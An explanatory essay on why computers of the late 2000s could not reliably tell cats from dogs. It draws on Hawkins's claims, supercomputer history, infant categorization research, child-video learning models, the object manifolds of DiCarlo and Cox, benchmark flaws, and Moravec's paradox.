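# Why the most capable computers of the late 2000s could not reliably tell cats from dogs, and what was inferred from it

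## What was claimed, and about which computers?

Telling cats from dogs in photographs is a task in computer vision, the part of computer science concerned with getting information about the world from images. Small children do it easily, but programs of the 2000s did it badly. For some years, people who wrote about artificial intelligence (AI) used this contrast as a stock example of what machines lacked, because the task needs no schooling and yet nobody could get even the largest computers in the world to do it reliably. Between 2012 and 2014, neural networks that learned from large collections of photographs closed the gap. Whether the example ever supported the conclusions people drew from it depends a good deal on exactly what they claimed and which computers they meant.

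Jeff Hawkins, the engineer who founded the handheld-computer companies Palm Computing and Handspring, later turned to brain theory. In the prologue to *On Intelligence* (2004), he and Sandra Blakeslee ask why people can tell a cat from a dog in an instant when a supercomputer "cannot make the distinction at all". They also ask why six-year-olds can hop from rock to rock in a streambed while the best robots lumber, and why three-year-olds are well on their way to mastering language while computers are not.

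The same book has a milder version. In a chapter on memory, the reader is to imagine pushing a button if a photograph contains a cat, but not if it contains a bear, a warthog or a turnip. People manage this in half a second or less, and for a computer of the day it was "difficult or impossible". (This is also a slightly different task. The program no longer has to separate two similar animals, but it has to cope with anything at all that might turn up in place of the cat.)

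Hawkins returned to the example in April 2007 in *Why Can't a Computer be more Like a Brain?* (also headed *Learn Like A Human*), an article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Hawkins (2007) wrote that by the age of five a child can understand speech, distinguish a cat from a dog, and play catch, but that computers and robots could currently do none of these. This version of the claim no longer mentions a supercomputer, and it blames computer scientists for not having worked out how to do these things after decades of research. The most useful version is in *Hierarchical Temporal Memory*, a technical paper from Hawkins's company Numenta. In a March 2007 version of the paper, Hawkins and George (2006) wrote that for visual pattern recognition and several other tasks humans find easy, "we have no viable algorithms". By November the claim had softened again. Purdue University's announcement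 of a Hawkins lecture, *Philip F. Bagwell Lecture* (2007), said that no existing computer could recognize pictures with anywhere near human ability.

These claims differ greatly in strength. If a supercomputer cannot make the distinction at all, no program should do better than a coin flip. The weaker claim, that computers are nowhere near human ability, could be true even if a program got four photographs in five right. It is much easier to defend, and is probably what Hawkins meant all along, given the hedge in the 2004 book.

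Hawkins and Blakeslee brought in a supercomputer to argue against a view they attributed to many AI researchers, that machines would become intelligent once they were big and fast enough. A neuron needs about five milliseconds to fire and reset, and a person spots the cat within half a second. They reasoned that the brain must therefore reach its answer through a chain of no more than a hundred neurons, and that no parallel computer, however large, can do anything useful in a hundred steps. They concluded that the brain retrieves such answers from memory rather than computing them.

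The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that a computer must fail. By the book's own figures, a computer's basic step is about five million times faster than a neuron's, so a single processor can perform half a billion steps in that half-second and could use a method that takes many more steps than the brain's. The obstacle in 2004 was that nobody knew what those steps should be.

### The fastest machines of 2008

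Within four years the hardware had become much faster. IBM built a computer named Roadrunner for Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, and on May 26, 2008 it became the first to sustain a quadrillion (10¹⁵) arithmetic operations per second, or one petaflop per second. The laboratory's *First to Break the petaFLOPS Barrier*, a fact sheet from that October, lists 278 racks weighing 250 tons and covering 5,200 square feet. Some of Roadrunner's processors were descendants of the chip in Sony's PlayStation 3 game console. The project cost roughly $120 million.

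Its rival was Jaguar, a Cray machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. TOP500 ranks the world's fastest computers twice a year, and its *November 2008* list put Roadrunner first at 1.105 petaflops and Jaguar second at 1.059. TOP500's *Highlights* for November 2009 put Jaguar first at 1.75 petaflops. These speeds all come from Linpack, a benchmark in which the machine solves an enormous system of linear equations. They measure how fast a computer does arithmetic that people already know how to set out, but not which other problems people can turn into arithmetic.

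The US government bought these machines to run scientific and military simulations, not to recognize pets. Roadrunner's main job was to simulate nuclear weapons, so that the United States could vouch for its stockpile without underground tests. Jaguar served civilian science. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Oak Ridge supercomputer is the world's fastest for science* (2008) describes climate work and simulations of burning fuel, of enzymes that break down plant matter for biofuel, and of radio waves heating the gas in a fusion reactor. It also describes Jaguar's growth from a machine of 26 teraflops (thousandths of a petaflop) in 2005 to one with a theoretical peak more than 60 times higher by late 2008.

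Computer vision had not made comparable gains. Los Alamos conceded in a June 2008 press release, *Roadrunner supercomputer puts research at a new scale*, that computers could not yet match people at flawlessly spotting an oncoming car or telling a friend from a stranger in a crowd.

Within about a week of Roadrunner's record, researchers at Los Alamos used the machine to run PetaVision, a simulation of more than a billion of the brain's visual neurons. The simulation reached 1.144 petaflops, in less precise arithmetic than Linpack requires. According to *PetaVision*, an article Brian Fishbine wrote for the laboratory, the program modeled only V1, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes take in. Each simulated neuron responded to an edge at a particular angle in a small square of the image. Neighboring neurons excited one another when the edges they had found nearly lined up,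 so smooth curves stood out and stray edges faded. This allowed PetaVision to find the border of a circle.

The record-setting run on the world's fastest computer used a vision program to pick out a circle. The team was testing one mechanism, not trying to recognize pets, so the result shouldn't count as a failure. But it does show that the machine was much faster than anyone knew how to make use of. The team's own estimate also suggests this. The human visual cortex has about 10 billion neurons, each with about 10,000 connections, and each neuron fires about 10 times a second. That makes 10¹⁵ operations a second, or one petaflop, if each signal crossing a connection counts as a single operation. The estimate is crude, but if it is even roughly right, Roadrunner could already have run the visual cortex in real time, had anyone known how to wire it up and what to teach it. Bigger versions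 of existing programs might have done better, and Roadrunner offered a first chance to find out, but Fishbine reports that the team doubted size alone would be enough.

The programs that did try to name objects ran on much less powerful computers. Steven Brumby, a member of the Los Alamos team, ran one called PetANNet on a standard workstation, where it needed about 38 seconds for a black-and-white image of 320 by 240 pixels. That is only one program, but it is fairly typical of a field in which most people worked on ordinary PCs. Running it on Roadrunner would have produced the same answers, including the wrong ones, faster. Hawkins used the word "supercomputer" for emphasis, and his claim was about what anyone knew how to program on any computer.

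### What the program has to work with

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. A black-and-white picture of 320 by 240 pixels is a list of 76,800 numbers, each giving the brightness of one small square, commonly from 0 for black to 255 for white. A color picture has three numbers per pixel. Nothing in the list is marked as an ear or a whisker. The program can't look the answer up either, because the same list almost never recurs. Hawkins and George point out that a camera with a million pixels, aimed at the real world, will hardly ever produce the same pattern twice. Even for the small black-and-white picture, the number of possible lists has about 185,000 digits.

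A classifier is a program that takes in a list of pixel brightness values and outputs one of a fixed set of answers, here "cat" or "dog". It could in principle work on these raw values, but researchers of the time nearly always first computed more informative numbers, called features, from the image. The classifier then based its decision on a few hundred or a few thousand features instead of the pixels.

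Brumby, Kenyon and colleagues (2009), in *Large-Scale Functional Models of Visual Cortex for Remote Sensing*, describe a system of this kind from the same laboratory. Its lowest layer compares each small patch of the image with a set of striped templates, light beside dark, at many angles and widths. Each comparison yields a number that is highest where the patch closely resembles the template. The next layer keeps only the largest response in each neighborhood, which makes the exact position of an edge matter less. Two further layers repeat the process with combinations of edges. What comes out is a single row of features for the whole image, and this goes to a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier of the period. In its simplest form an SVM computes a weighted sum,

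score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ + b,

where the f's are the features. It answers "cat" if the score is above zero and "dog" if it is below. Nobody types in the weights w and the constant b. The machine works them out from a training set, a collection of images that people have already labeled, by looking for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the two classes.

A program could get its training images right by memorizing them, so researchers judge it by its score on a test set of images not used in training. In one experiment, Brumby and colleagues took 100 kinds of object from a public collection and, for each kind, trained on 30 images and tested on 30 others.

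Another of their experiments shows how much this matters. The system had to mark the pixels that belonged to vehicles in an aerial photograph of a city. It found 90% of the vehicle pixels in the image it had trained on, but only 30.4% in a new image. Its accuracy, the share of all pixels it classified correctly, fell only from 96.0% to 92.5%, because vehicles cover little of a city. The published rates imply that only about one pixel in twenty of the new image belonged to a vehicle, so a program that answered "no vehicle" everywhere would have scored about 95%, higher than the real system. An accuracy figure is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score available for guessing. With equal numbers of cats and dogs that score is 50%, which makes the pet problem unusually easy to grade.

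### Three meanings of "without explicit programming"

People often say that children can recognize cats "without explicit programming" and that machines could not. The phrase conflates at least three different things.

"Without explicit programming" can mean that nobody writes the rules. If a person did write them, they would decide that pointed ears and a short muzzle make a cat, then write code to find ears and muzzles. An SVM needs no such rules because it derives its boundary from examples. Machines had worked without explicit programming in this sense for years when Hawkins wrote, and they still had difficulty telling cats from dogs.

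A stricter meaning is that nobody designs the features either. The striped templates in the Los Alamos system came from a formula that researchers chose, with typical settings taken from experiments on real visual neurons. The SVM learned only from the output of those templates. Brumby and colleagues also built a version that learned its own templates, and compared the two on photographs with and without animals. The version with learned templates was less accurate at first but caught up as the training set grew.

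The strictest meaning is that nobody supplies labels: the machine gets the pictures and no word about what is in them. Parts of a system can work this way even where the whole does not. To learn its lowest layer of templates, the Los Alamos program took 18 million patches, each 5 by 5 pixels, from 600 photographs, with no labels attached. For every patch x it found the template w that responded most strongly, with strength y, and shifted it by

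Δw = α · y · (x − y · w),

where α is a small number that sets the pace of learning. In effect the winning template moves a little toward the patch it has just matched. Of 128 templates about 100 ended up in regular use, and they looked much like the edge and bar detectors that researchers had been designing by hand. But the last step, deciding between "animal" and "no animal", still relied on people's labels. It more or less has to. A machine without any labels might sort photographs into two heaps, and somebody would still have to tell it which heap goes by the name "cat".

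Even when a computer learns from data, a person has written the learning rule and chosen the number of templates and the size of the patches, so every computer needs some programming. Hawkins and George distinguished only between traditional computers, for which a programmer writes a specific program for each problem, and machines that learn from exposure to data. That distinction is too coarse to describe the networks of 2012 to 2014, which no longer used hand-designed features but still used human labels.

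"Common sense" is also ambiguous. It can mean perception, which is what telling a cat from a dog in a photograph tests, or knowledge, such as knowing that a cat will object to a bath and is still in the house when it walks behind the curtain. A person can have the knowledge without sight or hearing. Hawkins and Blakeslee mention Helen Keller, who had neither and became a more skillful writer than most people who have both. Similarly, a program could sort pet photographs perfectly without containing a single fact about pets. Most of Hawkins's examples concern perception and movement, but in the 2007 article he also complains that the program that beat the world chess champion could not talk about chess or learn backgammon, which better vision would not have fixed.

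## How do young children tell cats from dogs?

People who compared children with computers mostly took it for granted that young children can tell cats from dogs. Hawkins put the age at five in his 2007 article, and nobody doubts that a five-year-old who knows both words can do it. Developmental psychologists have found what looks like the beginning of the skill at three or four months, but infants' ability at that age is much narrower than the popular claim suggests.

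### What looking times reveal

Three-month-old infants can't name or point at things, but they look longer at things that are new to them. *Evidence for representations of perceptually similar natural categories* (Quinn, Eimas and Rosenkrantz, 1993) used this tendency to test whether infants form categories. Each infant lay on a parent's lap facing two photographs while an experimenter behind a peephole timed how long the infant looked at each. In the experiment most relevant here, 24 infants aged three or four months saw either 12 cats or 12 dogs, in pairs shown for 15 seconds each, for a total of 90 seconds. Each infant then saw a new cat beside a new dog, twice, for 10 seconds each time.

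If the infant has only memorized the first 12 animals, it should look at the new cat and the new dog for the same amount of time, because they are equally unfamiliar. If it has formed a general impression of cats, it should look longer at the dog, because the new cat resembles the ones it has already seen.

Infants who had started with cats spent 65.1% of their looking time on the dog, reliably more than half. Those who had started with dogs spent 50.2% on the cat, which is no preference. So the category infants formed from cats excluded dogs, but the category they formed from dogs included cats.

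Quinn and colleagues checked several more mundane explanations. Infants who had seen neither set had no preference for dogs over cats. Infants could tell one cat from another, and one dog from another. After a series of dogs, they preferred a bird to a new dog, so they had formed a category, but a broad one. The most likely explanation was that the dogs varied more than the cats. When two further groups of 12 infants saw a less varied set of dogs, both groups then preferred the cat, at 63.4% and 65.1%.

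These percentages are shares of looking time averaged over a group, so they can't meaningfully be compared with a program's accuracy. The groups were also small. Infants' scores after seeing the dogs varied so much that the difference between the two original groups was not itself statistically significant. Ten more infants did not finish, eight of them because they looked almost entirely at one side. The photographs were easy, since each showed a single animal against a simple background and the researchers had made all the animals nearly the same size.

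Infants seem to rely mainly on the head. Quinn and Eimas (1996), in *Perceptual Cues That Permit Categorical Differentiation of Animal Species by Infants*, traced the distinction to the face and head region in a series of eight experiments. Spencer and colleagues (1997), in *Heads You Win, Tails You Lose*, made composite pictures with a cat's head on a dog's body and the reverse, and four-month-olds categorized them by head and face. Even an outline is enough: in *Perceptual categorization of cat and dog silhouettes by 3- to 4-month-old infants* (2001), infants separated the two animals from the silhouette of the head, but not from that of the body. (One of the better computer programs for the task, about a decade later, also relied on the head.)

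### A network that worked from measurements

A very small neural network, a program made of simple units joined by adjustable connections, can reproduce the odd difference between starting with cats and starting with dogs. In *A Connectionist Account of Asymmetric Category Learning in Early Infancy*, Mareschal, French and Quinn (2000) took ten measurements of each animal in the 36 photographs from 1993: head length and width, the distance between the eyes, the distance between the ears, ear length, nose length and width, leg length, and overall height and width. They scaled these from 0 to 1 and fed them to a network with ten input units, eight hidden units and ten output units.

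The network's task was to reproduce its ten inputs at its outputs. Since everything had to pass through only eight hidden units, the network could not simply copy the numbers and had to find regularities in them. Its error on an animal was

E = (o₁ − t₁)² + (o₂ − t₂)² + … + (o₁₀ − t₁₀)²,

where the t's are the true measurements and the o's are the outputs. Mareschal and colleagues treated this error as the counterpart of looking time, on the theory that an infant keeps looking at a picture until some internal picture of it is good enough.

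The researchers trained 50 networks on each kind of animal, two photographs at a time, as the infants had seen them. In a version where every network had to reach the same standard before moving on, networks trained on cats had an average error of 0.26 for a new cat and 0.45 for a new dog. Networks trained on dogs had an average error of 0.35 for a new dog and 0.41 for a new cat, a much smaller gap, which matched the infants' bias.

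This follows from the measurements. When converted back to millimeters on the photograph, the dogs' nose widths average 6.8 with a standard deviation of 2.6, while the cats' average 3.2 with a standard deviation of 0.9. Nearly every cat therefore has a nose that a dog could have, but most dogs have noses too wide for a cat. On all ten measurements together, half of the cats fall within two standard deviations of the average dog, but only two of the 18 dogs fall that close to the average cat. So a network that has adapted to dogs can handle most cats, but one that has adapted to cats can't handle most dogs.

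Mareschal and colleagues then used the network to predict that mixing in a few animals of the other kind would not help infants notice the contrast. They tested 48 infants and got the predicted result. After seeing eight cats and four dogs, infants spent 58.3% of their looking time on a new dog, and after eight dogs and four cats they spent 47.7% on a new cat. This time the difference between the groups was statistically significant.

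French, Mareschal and colleagues (2004) ran a stronger test in *The Role of Bottom-Up Processing in Perceptual Categorization*, using new photographs of similar-looking dogs and very dissimilar cats. The bias reversed in both the networks and the infants. It disappeared with a set in which neither animal's range of measurements contained the other's. This is hard to explain if infants already know cats and dogs from home. They seem to form the category during the experiment, from whatever pictures they see. Ten adults sorted two such sets without any hint about the categories and got 718 of 720 answers right.

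The network may not be a good model of three- to four-month-olds. Mermillod and colleagues (2013) argued that it fits older infants better. Most important for the comparison with computers, the network was never given photographs. A person had already found the head in each picture, decided where the nose ended and the muzzle began, and allowed for the animal's pose. The table gives five of the 18 dogs an ear separation of zero, presumably because only one ear was visible.

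Once a person has found and measured the parts of each animal, a computer has little left to do. Using the published measurements, a rule that calls an animal a dog if its nose is at least 5 millimeters wide sorts 32 of the 36 photographs correctly, or 89%. That figure slightly overstates the rule's accuracy because the cutoff comes from the same 36 photographs, and the rule would fail if the animals were not all about the same size. Still, it means that explicit programming was adequate for telling cats from dogs when a person took the measurements. French and colleagues assume that an infant's visual system can pick out such parts using low-level routines that divide a shape into components. That may be right about infants, but nobody could write computer routines that did it reliably for ordinary photographs.

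### Seeing the difference and knowing the word

Toddlers often call cats, sheep and other four-legged animals "doggie", a habit psychologists call overextension. This is compatible with the view that infants can tell cats from dogs at three months, because naming animals and seeing the differences between them are separate abilities. A child who calls a cat "doggie" may see that the animal is different but have no better word for it. An infant who looks longer at a dog after seeing a series of cats has no words at all, and presumably knows nothing about dogs beyond how they look.

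Children's early categories may also differ from adults'. Quinn and colleagues discuss the psychologist Carolyn Mervis's proposal that a young child's "cat" can include lions and panthers. They also describe experiments in which Jean Mandler's group recorded the order in which children touched objects. At 18 months, children separated animals from vehicles, but they did not separate cats from horses until sometime between 24 and 30 months. Three-month-olds therefore make a finer distinction when tested by where they look than 18-month-olds do when tested by what they touch. The two methods probably measure different things, because looking requires only that a child see a difference, while touching also depends on which differences the child treats as important.

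A classifier's task is closer to naming, because it must answer "cat" or "dog" every time. The infants never took that test, and a toddler in the "doggie" phase would do badly at it. The popular claim holds for a child of four or five, who has had years to learn.

### How much a two-year-old has seen

A child who is awake half the time has had 8,760 hours of visual experience by age two. Some researchers assume ten waking hours a day, which gives 7,300 hours, or about 131 million video frames at five frames a second. At ten hours a day, an infant of 100 days has already had about 1,000 hours of visual experience before researchers show them the first photograph in a laboratory.

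Most of those frames are nearly identical to the ones before them, and few contain a cat. A child may know only one or two cats but see them from every side, hundreds of times. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets found in infants' repeated visual experiences of individual objects* (2025) proposes that this repetition is how infants generalize from so few examples. Pets at home also seem to help. Hayward (2016), on the news site PsyPost, reported a study in which infants who lived with animals learned to categorize them at a younger age. Even a newborn's poor eyesight may be useful. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that vision models recognized objects more robustly when trained on video that went from gray to color and from blurred to sharp.

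### Training machines on a child's view

Researchers can now give a machine some of what a child sees. For *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong, Wang and colleagues used recordings from a head-mounted camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video, with transcribed speech, covered about 1% of the child's waking hours over that period. One neural network turned each video frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training made the two lists more similar if the frame and the words came from the same moment, and less similar if they didn't.

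In the test, the model had to choose which of four pictures matched a word, so guessing would score 25%. It scored 61.6% on frames from the child's own surroundings, which covered 22 concepts, including "cat". A copy trained on randomly mismatched words and frames scored 26.7%, so the model's accuracy depended on the original pairing. The original model scored only 34.7% on photographs of 64 kinds of object against a white background, including cats and dogs. CLIP, a similar model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 99.4% on the same photographs.

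The model learned something from only 61 hours of recordings, which is impressive, but it clearly did not understand cats as well as a toddler does. Its training also relied on people to transcribe the speech, and on a parent's remarks, which act as unreliable labels. Vong and colleagues estimate that one deliberately labeled frame was worth at least seven frames with ordinary talk. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, repeated the exercise separately for three children, so the first result is unlikely to have been a fluke of one child's recordings.

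A more serious objection is that the model went through the same shuffled recordings up to 400 times, while a child lives through each day once. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers has argued that such differences undermine any conclusion about children. Jiang, Yang and colleagues responded in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) by training a model on one child's recordings a single time, in order. Without other changes, the score fell to 27.5%, barely above guessing. When they divided the video into events and let the system store and replay earlier scenes, it reached 43.4%, compared with 57.3% for the old method. This is a partial answer at best, because the memory could hold up to 60% of the recording.

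*EgoBabyVLM* (2026) puts the collection that Vong's group drew on at about 400 hours from three children, and a newer one, BabyView, at more than 800. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 868 hours of BabyView, about three months of waking life. The model received one video frame and a tenth of a slightly later one, and had to fill in the rest of the later frame. To do this well, it had to learn how things move. The researchers could then extract from it which of two points was farther away (with over 90% accuracy) and where one object ended and the next began. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks. But the model learned no named categories, so although it could separate a cat from the sofa, it had nothing that corresponded to "cat".

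Aw and colleagues also note that earlier models trained on video of what children see still do much worse than similar models trained on curated photographs. Children manage with the same kind of input, so either they learn from it more efficiently than these models do, or they start with something the models lack.

Researchers have also used brain scans to study even younger infants. Ellis, Yates and colleagues (2025) mapped infants' visual areas by showing them films, in *Movies reveal the fine-grained organization of infant visual cortex*. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) then got usable scans from 101 awake two-month-olds, in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months of age*. The infants looked at pictures of 12 kinds of thing, including cats but not dogs. In a region that adults use to recognize objects, pictures of the same kind of thing already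 produced similar patterns of activity, even after the researchers allowed for size, color and simple aspects of shape. The patterns also differed between animate and inanimate things, weakly at two months and much more strongly at nine months.

The researchers compared these patterns with those inside AlexNet, a 2012 convolutional network (it applies the same small learned filters across the whole image, layer after layer). A trained AlexNet matched the infants better than an untrained one, whether or not it had been trained with labels. *Vision Models Capture Complementary Representations in Children That Converge in Adults* (Bersch, Schaumlöffel and colleagues, 2026) has since extended this kind of comparison to children.

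The match with a trained network shows that two-month-olds' brains contain the sort of features that a machine can learn from images. It doesn't show that a two-month-old can tell a cat from a dog, since the patterns only become clear when researchers pool data from many infants. O'Doherty and colleagues leave open whether the infants also learned these features, in perhaps 700 waking hours of blurry vision, or whether evolution supplied them before birth.

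## Why was a task easy for a child hard for a machine?

Pictures of the same kind of thing already produce similar patterns of activity in a two-month-old's brain. A program starts with only the pixel values, which aren't similar across such pictures. A color photograph 250 pixels wide and 250 high consists of 187,500 numbers, three for each pixel, and a very small change in the scene can alter most of them.

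Suppose a photograph shows a close-up of a tabby cat with vertical stripes, each five pixels wide. Each pixel's brightness, which stands in here for its three color values, is 160 in the light stripes and 80 in the dark ones. If the cat moves five pixels to the left, the light and dark stripes trade places, and every number on its flank changes by 80. If a plain dog with a brightness of 120 takes the cat's original place instead, those numbers change by only 40. A program that compares pictures number by number will therefore rate the dog as more similar to the original cat than the same cat moved by 2% of the picture's width.

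Real coats are less regular than this, but the same thing happens wherever a picture has texture. If the camera moves instead of the cat, the background shifts too. If someone dims the lamp by half, every number in the list falls by roughly half.

The possibilities also multiply when these changes combine. A cat that fits in a box of 150 by 150 pixels can sit in 101 × 101 = 10,201 places in the frame. With ten sizes, 36 viewing directions and ten kinds of lighting, one cat holding one pose in front of one wall gives about 37 million different lists of pixel values (very roughly, since a smaller cat has more places to sit). That is too many to store as photographs and search for the closest match, and a cat with a different coat would add millions more.

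### Why written rules failed

People recognize cats without comparing pixels. If asked how, they might mention the pointed ears, and a programmer could try to write that as a rule. But a program can't use the word "ear" until someone defines it in terms of pixel values. A plausible definition is two straight edges that meet at a sharp angle on top of a rounded shape, where an edge is any place where brightness jumps by more than, say, 30.

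A brightness threshold can detect the edge of an ear with a brightness of 140 in front of a wall with a brightness of 90, because the difference is 50. With half the light, the values are 70 and 45, and the difference of 25 is too small to detect. The programmer can lower the threshold to 20 to detect the ear again, but the program will then also detect the weave of the carpet and the folds in the sofa.

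Light is probably the easiest of the problems. Pointed ears are not a reliable sign of a cat. A cat in profile may show only one ear, a cat curled up asleep may show none, and an angry cat flattens both. German shepherds, huskies and corgis have pointed ears, while Scottish Fold cats don't. A black cat on a black sofa has no visible edge where the ear ends. The corner of a cushion and the gable of a house both have two straight edges that meet at a point, as a pointed ear does.

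Adding more rules does not solve the problem, because each new rule depends on finding another part of the animal, and finding parts was the original difficulty. If a program identifies cats by their pointed ears, it will also accept huskies. Checking for a short muzzle as well would exclude huskies but not Boston terriers, which have pointed ears and short muzzles. The program also cannot measure the length of a muzzle that points straight at the camera. It would have to determine which way the animal is facing before it could choose the right rule, and to do that it would first have to find the head.

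The main obstacle was measuring the animal in an image, not using the measurements to decide whether it was a cat or a dog. Once a person had measured the animals in the 1993 infant study, nose width alone was enough to sort most of them. But nobody could write a dependable procedure for computing nose width from an image's 187,500 numbers.

### Tangled images

The neuroscientists DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, described this difficulty geometrically. A picture with two pixels is a point on a sheet of graph paper, with one axis for each pixel, and a picture with three pixels is a point in a room. A picture of 120 by 120 pixels is a point in a space with 14,400 dimensions. Nobody can visualize that space, but the arithmetic works the same way.

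As a face turns, its point moves along a curved path through this space. All the images that one face could produce, in every pose, position, size and light, form a curved surface, which DiCarlo and Cox call the object's manifold. Recognizing the face means telling which surface a point lies on. If the surfaces for two faces lie side by side, a flat boundary can separate them, and the weighted sum in a simple SVM provides one.

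The surfaces for two different objects usually don't lie side by side. DiCarlo and Cox plotted them for computer models of two faces, which they named Joe and Sam. Although they made only mild changes in pose, position, size and lighting, the two surfaces were tangled like two sheets of paper crumpled together. The surfaces never cross, so each image still contains the information about whose face it is. But no flat cut can separate all the images of Joe from all the images of Sam.

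The striped cat shows how this can happen even with two neighboring pixels. The cat produces the values (160, 80), or (80, 160) after it has moved. The plain dog produces (120, 120), which is exactly halfway between them. Suppose a weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b comes out above zero for both pictures of the cat. Adding those two sums together and halving the result gives

120w₁ + 120w₂ + b > 0,

so the program calls the dog a cat too. No choice of weights avoids this.

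An easy solution is to replace the two pixel values with a single feature, the size of the difference between them, |x₁ − x₂|. This is 80 for both pictures of the cat and 0 for the dog, so a cutoff of 40 separates them. In half the light, the cat's value drops to the cutoff, but dividing the difference by the sum x₁ + x₂ gives one third for the cat in either light. The new feature uses only information already in the pixels, but puts it in a form that a very simple rule can use, which is what DiCarlo and Cox mean by untangling.

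Anyone can find the formula for two pixels and two coats, but nobody knew one for an image of 187,500 numbers that would work across poses, breeds and backgrounds. Researchers of the time tried to get closer with hand-designed features that change little when an object shifts or the light changes.

DiCarlo and Cox describe recordings from about 200 neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. A weighted sum of those neurons' activity was enough to identify the kind of object within 300 milliseconds, despite changes in its position and size. More elaborate classifiers did not do much better. The same simple classifiers failed on an equal number of simulated neurons from V1, the first visual area. So most of the processing that makes objects easy to tell apart seems to happen between those two areas, with each stage taking about 20 milliseconds.

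This makes PetaVision, the simulation of V1 on Roadrunner, look less promising as a way to tell cats from dogs. When DiCarlo and Cox simulated 500 V1 neurons looking at Joe and Sam, the two faces remained as tangled as before. They could simulate the later stage only by giving the artificial neurons the desired responses directly, and they wrote that nobody yet knew how to produce such responses from real images.

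The account therefore describes the problem more than it solves it, but DiCarlo and Cox did suggest where to look for a solution. V1 has about 100 times as many neurons as the retina has output cells, which spreads the data out and may make a flat cut easier to find. Each stage might also devote most of its neurons to patterns that are common in the world. And because images seen moments apart usually show the same object, a system could use time to learn which changes don't matter, as a child can by watching the family cat walk across the room. They expected the visual system to flatten the surfaces in many small steps and to learn to do so mostly without labels.

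### A benchmark that hid the problem

If variation makes recognition hard, programs will look better than they are when tested on photographs with little variation. *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?* (Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo, 2008) showed that this had happened with Caltech101, one of the field's standard tests. Caltech101 has 9,144 photographs in 101 categories, plus a category for backgrounds, so guessing scores less than 1%. Several programs had recently passed 60%, and many researchers took this as a sign of real progress.

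Pinto and colleagues tested a deliberately crude competitor. It converted each photograph to grayscale, shrank it so that the longer side measured 150 pixels, and compared every part of it with 96 striped templates, which covered 16 angles and six stripe widths. It then evened out the responses, reduced them to 86,400 numbers, compressed those further and passed them to an SVM. The model was only a rough sketch of V1. It had no mechanism to handle changes in position, size or pose, and neuroscientists would have expected it to do badly.

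The crude model scored 61% after training on 15 photographs per category and 67% after training on 30. This was as good as or better than five recently published systems, though a 2007 method that combined several of those approaches did better. An SVM that worked directly from the pixel values scored only 16% and 17%, so the templates clearly helped. Either the model was an overlooked breakthrough, or the test did not measure what people thought it did.

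To find out, Pinto and colleagues built a test that should have been much easier. It had two categories, cars and planes, with only a handful of different models of each. They generated the pictures by computer so they could control how much each object varied in position, size and pose. The crude model did well when the objects barely varied. As the variation grew, its accuracy fell quickly and eventually reached 50%, the same as guessing.

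A shortage of training images did not explain the difficulty. The main experiment used 100 per category, and raising that to 1,530 improved accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points at one of the intermediate levels of variation.

The high score on Caltech101 therefore came from regularities in the photographs. Photographers had framed most of them carefully, so the object tended to appear in a predictable place, and the backgrounds were correlated with the categories. A program can identify many airplane photographs by recognizing sky. According to *A High-Throughput Screening Approach*, a 2009 follow-up, the V1 sketch also matched or beat purpose-built programs on several standard sets of face photographs.

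Pinto and colleagues chose a model that they expected to fail, so its failure on cars and planes doesn't show that the best programs of 2008 would have failed too. *Feedforward object-vision models only tolerate small image variations compared to human* (2014) partly filled this gap by comparing several recognition models with people. The models did poorly once the variation was large. *Humans and Deep Networks Largely Agree* (Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues, 2016) found that people have trouble with variation too, and mostly with the same kinds as neural networks.

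The number of categories is a poor guide to a task's difficulty. Choosing between two animals can be harder than choosing among 102 kinds of object if the pictures of the animals vary enough. Cats and dogs also resemble each other far more than cars and planes do, and their bodies bend into different shapes. The infants in the 1993 study saw photographs with very little of this variation.

### Moravec's paradox

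Variation explains why a program has trouble recognizing cats, but not why this surprised so many people or why other abilities seemed to show the same pattern. The best-known general account is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was fairly easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility.

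*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how researchers discovered that tasks easy for a child could be hard for a machine. By 1965, computers could prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as college freshmen. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. The best of these robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and many failed completely. Two decades later, Carnegie Mellon had desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but roboticists could still build only a complicated and unreliable machine for moving the pieces.

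Moravec's explanation was evolutionary, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Our ancestors' survival has depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old.
2. Natural selection has therefore had time to organize large parts of the brain very efficiently for seeing and moving, but not for reasoning.
3. By any absolute standard, people see superbly and reason rather badly. They don't notice, because every other person and most animals can see too, and because nothing reasoned better than people did until computers arrived.
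4. An engineer who wants to match people at vision has to match an excellent performer. At arithmetic or chess, the engineer has to match only a mediocre one.

Arithmetic illustrates the last two steps. In 1873, after several years of work, William Shanks finished calculating pi by hand to 707 digits, but the digits after the 527th were wrong. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits. Steve Newman makes a similar point in Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, writing that people may think running is easy until they see a cheetah do it.

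Decent evidence suggests that vision takes up a lot of the brain. According to DiCarlo and Cox, about half of the neocortex in macaque monkeys is devoted to it. Moravec concluded that machines mainly needed much more computing power, though they would also need better software.

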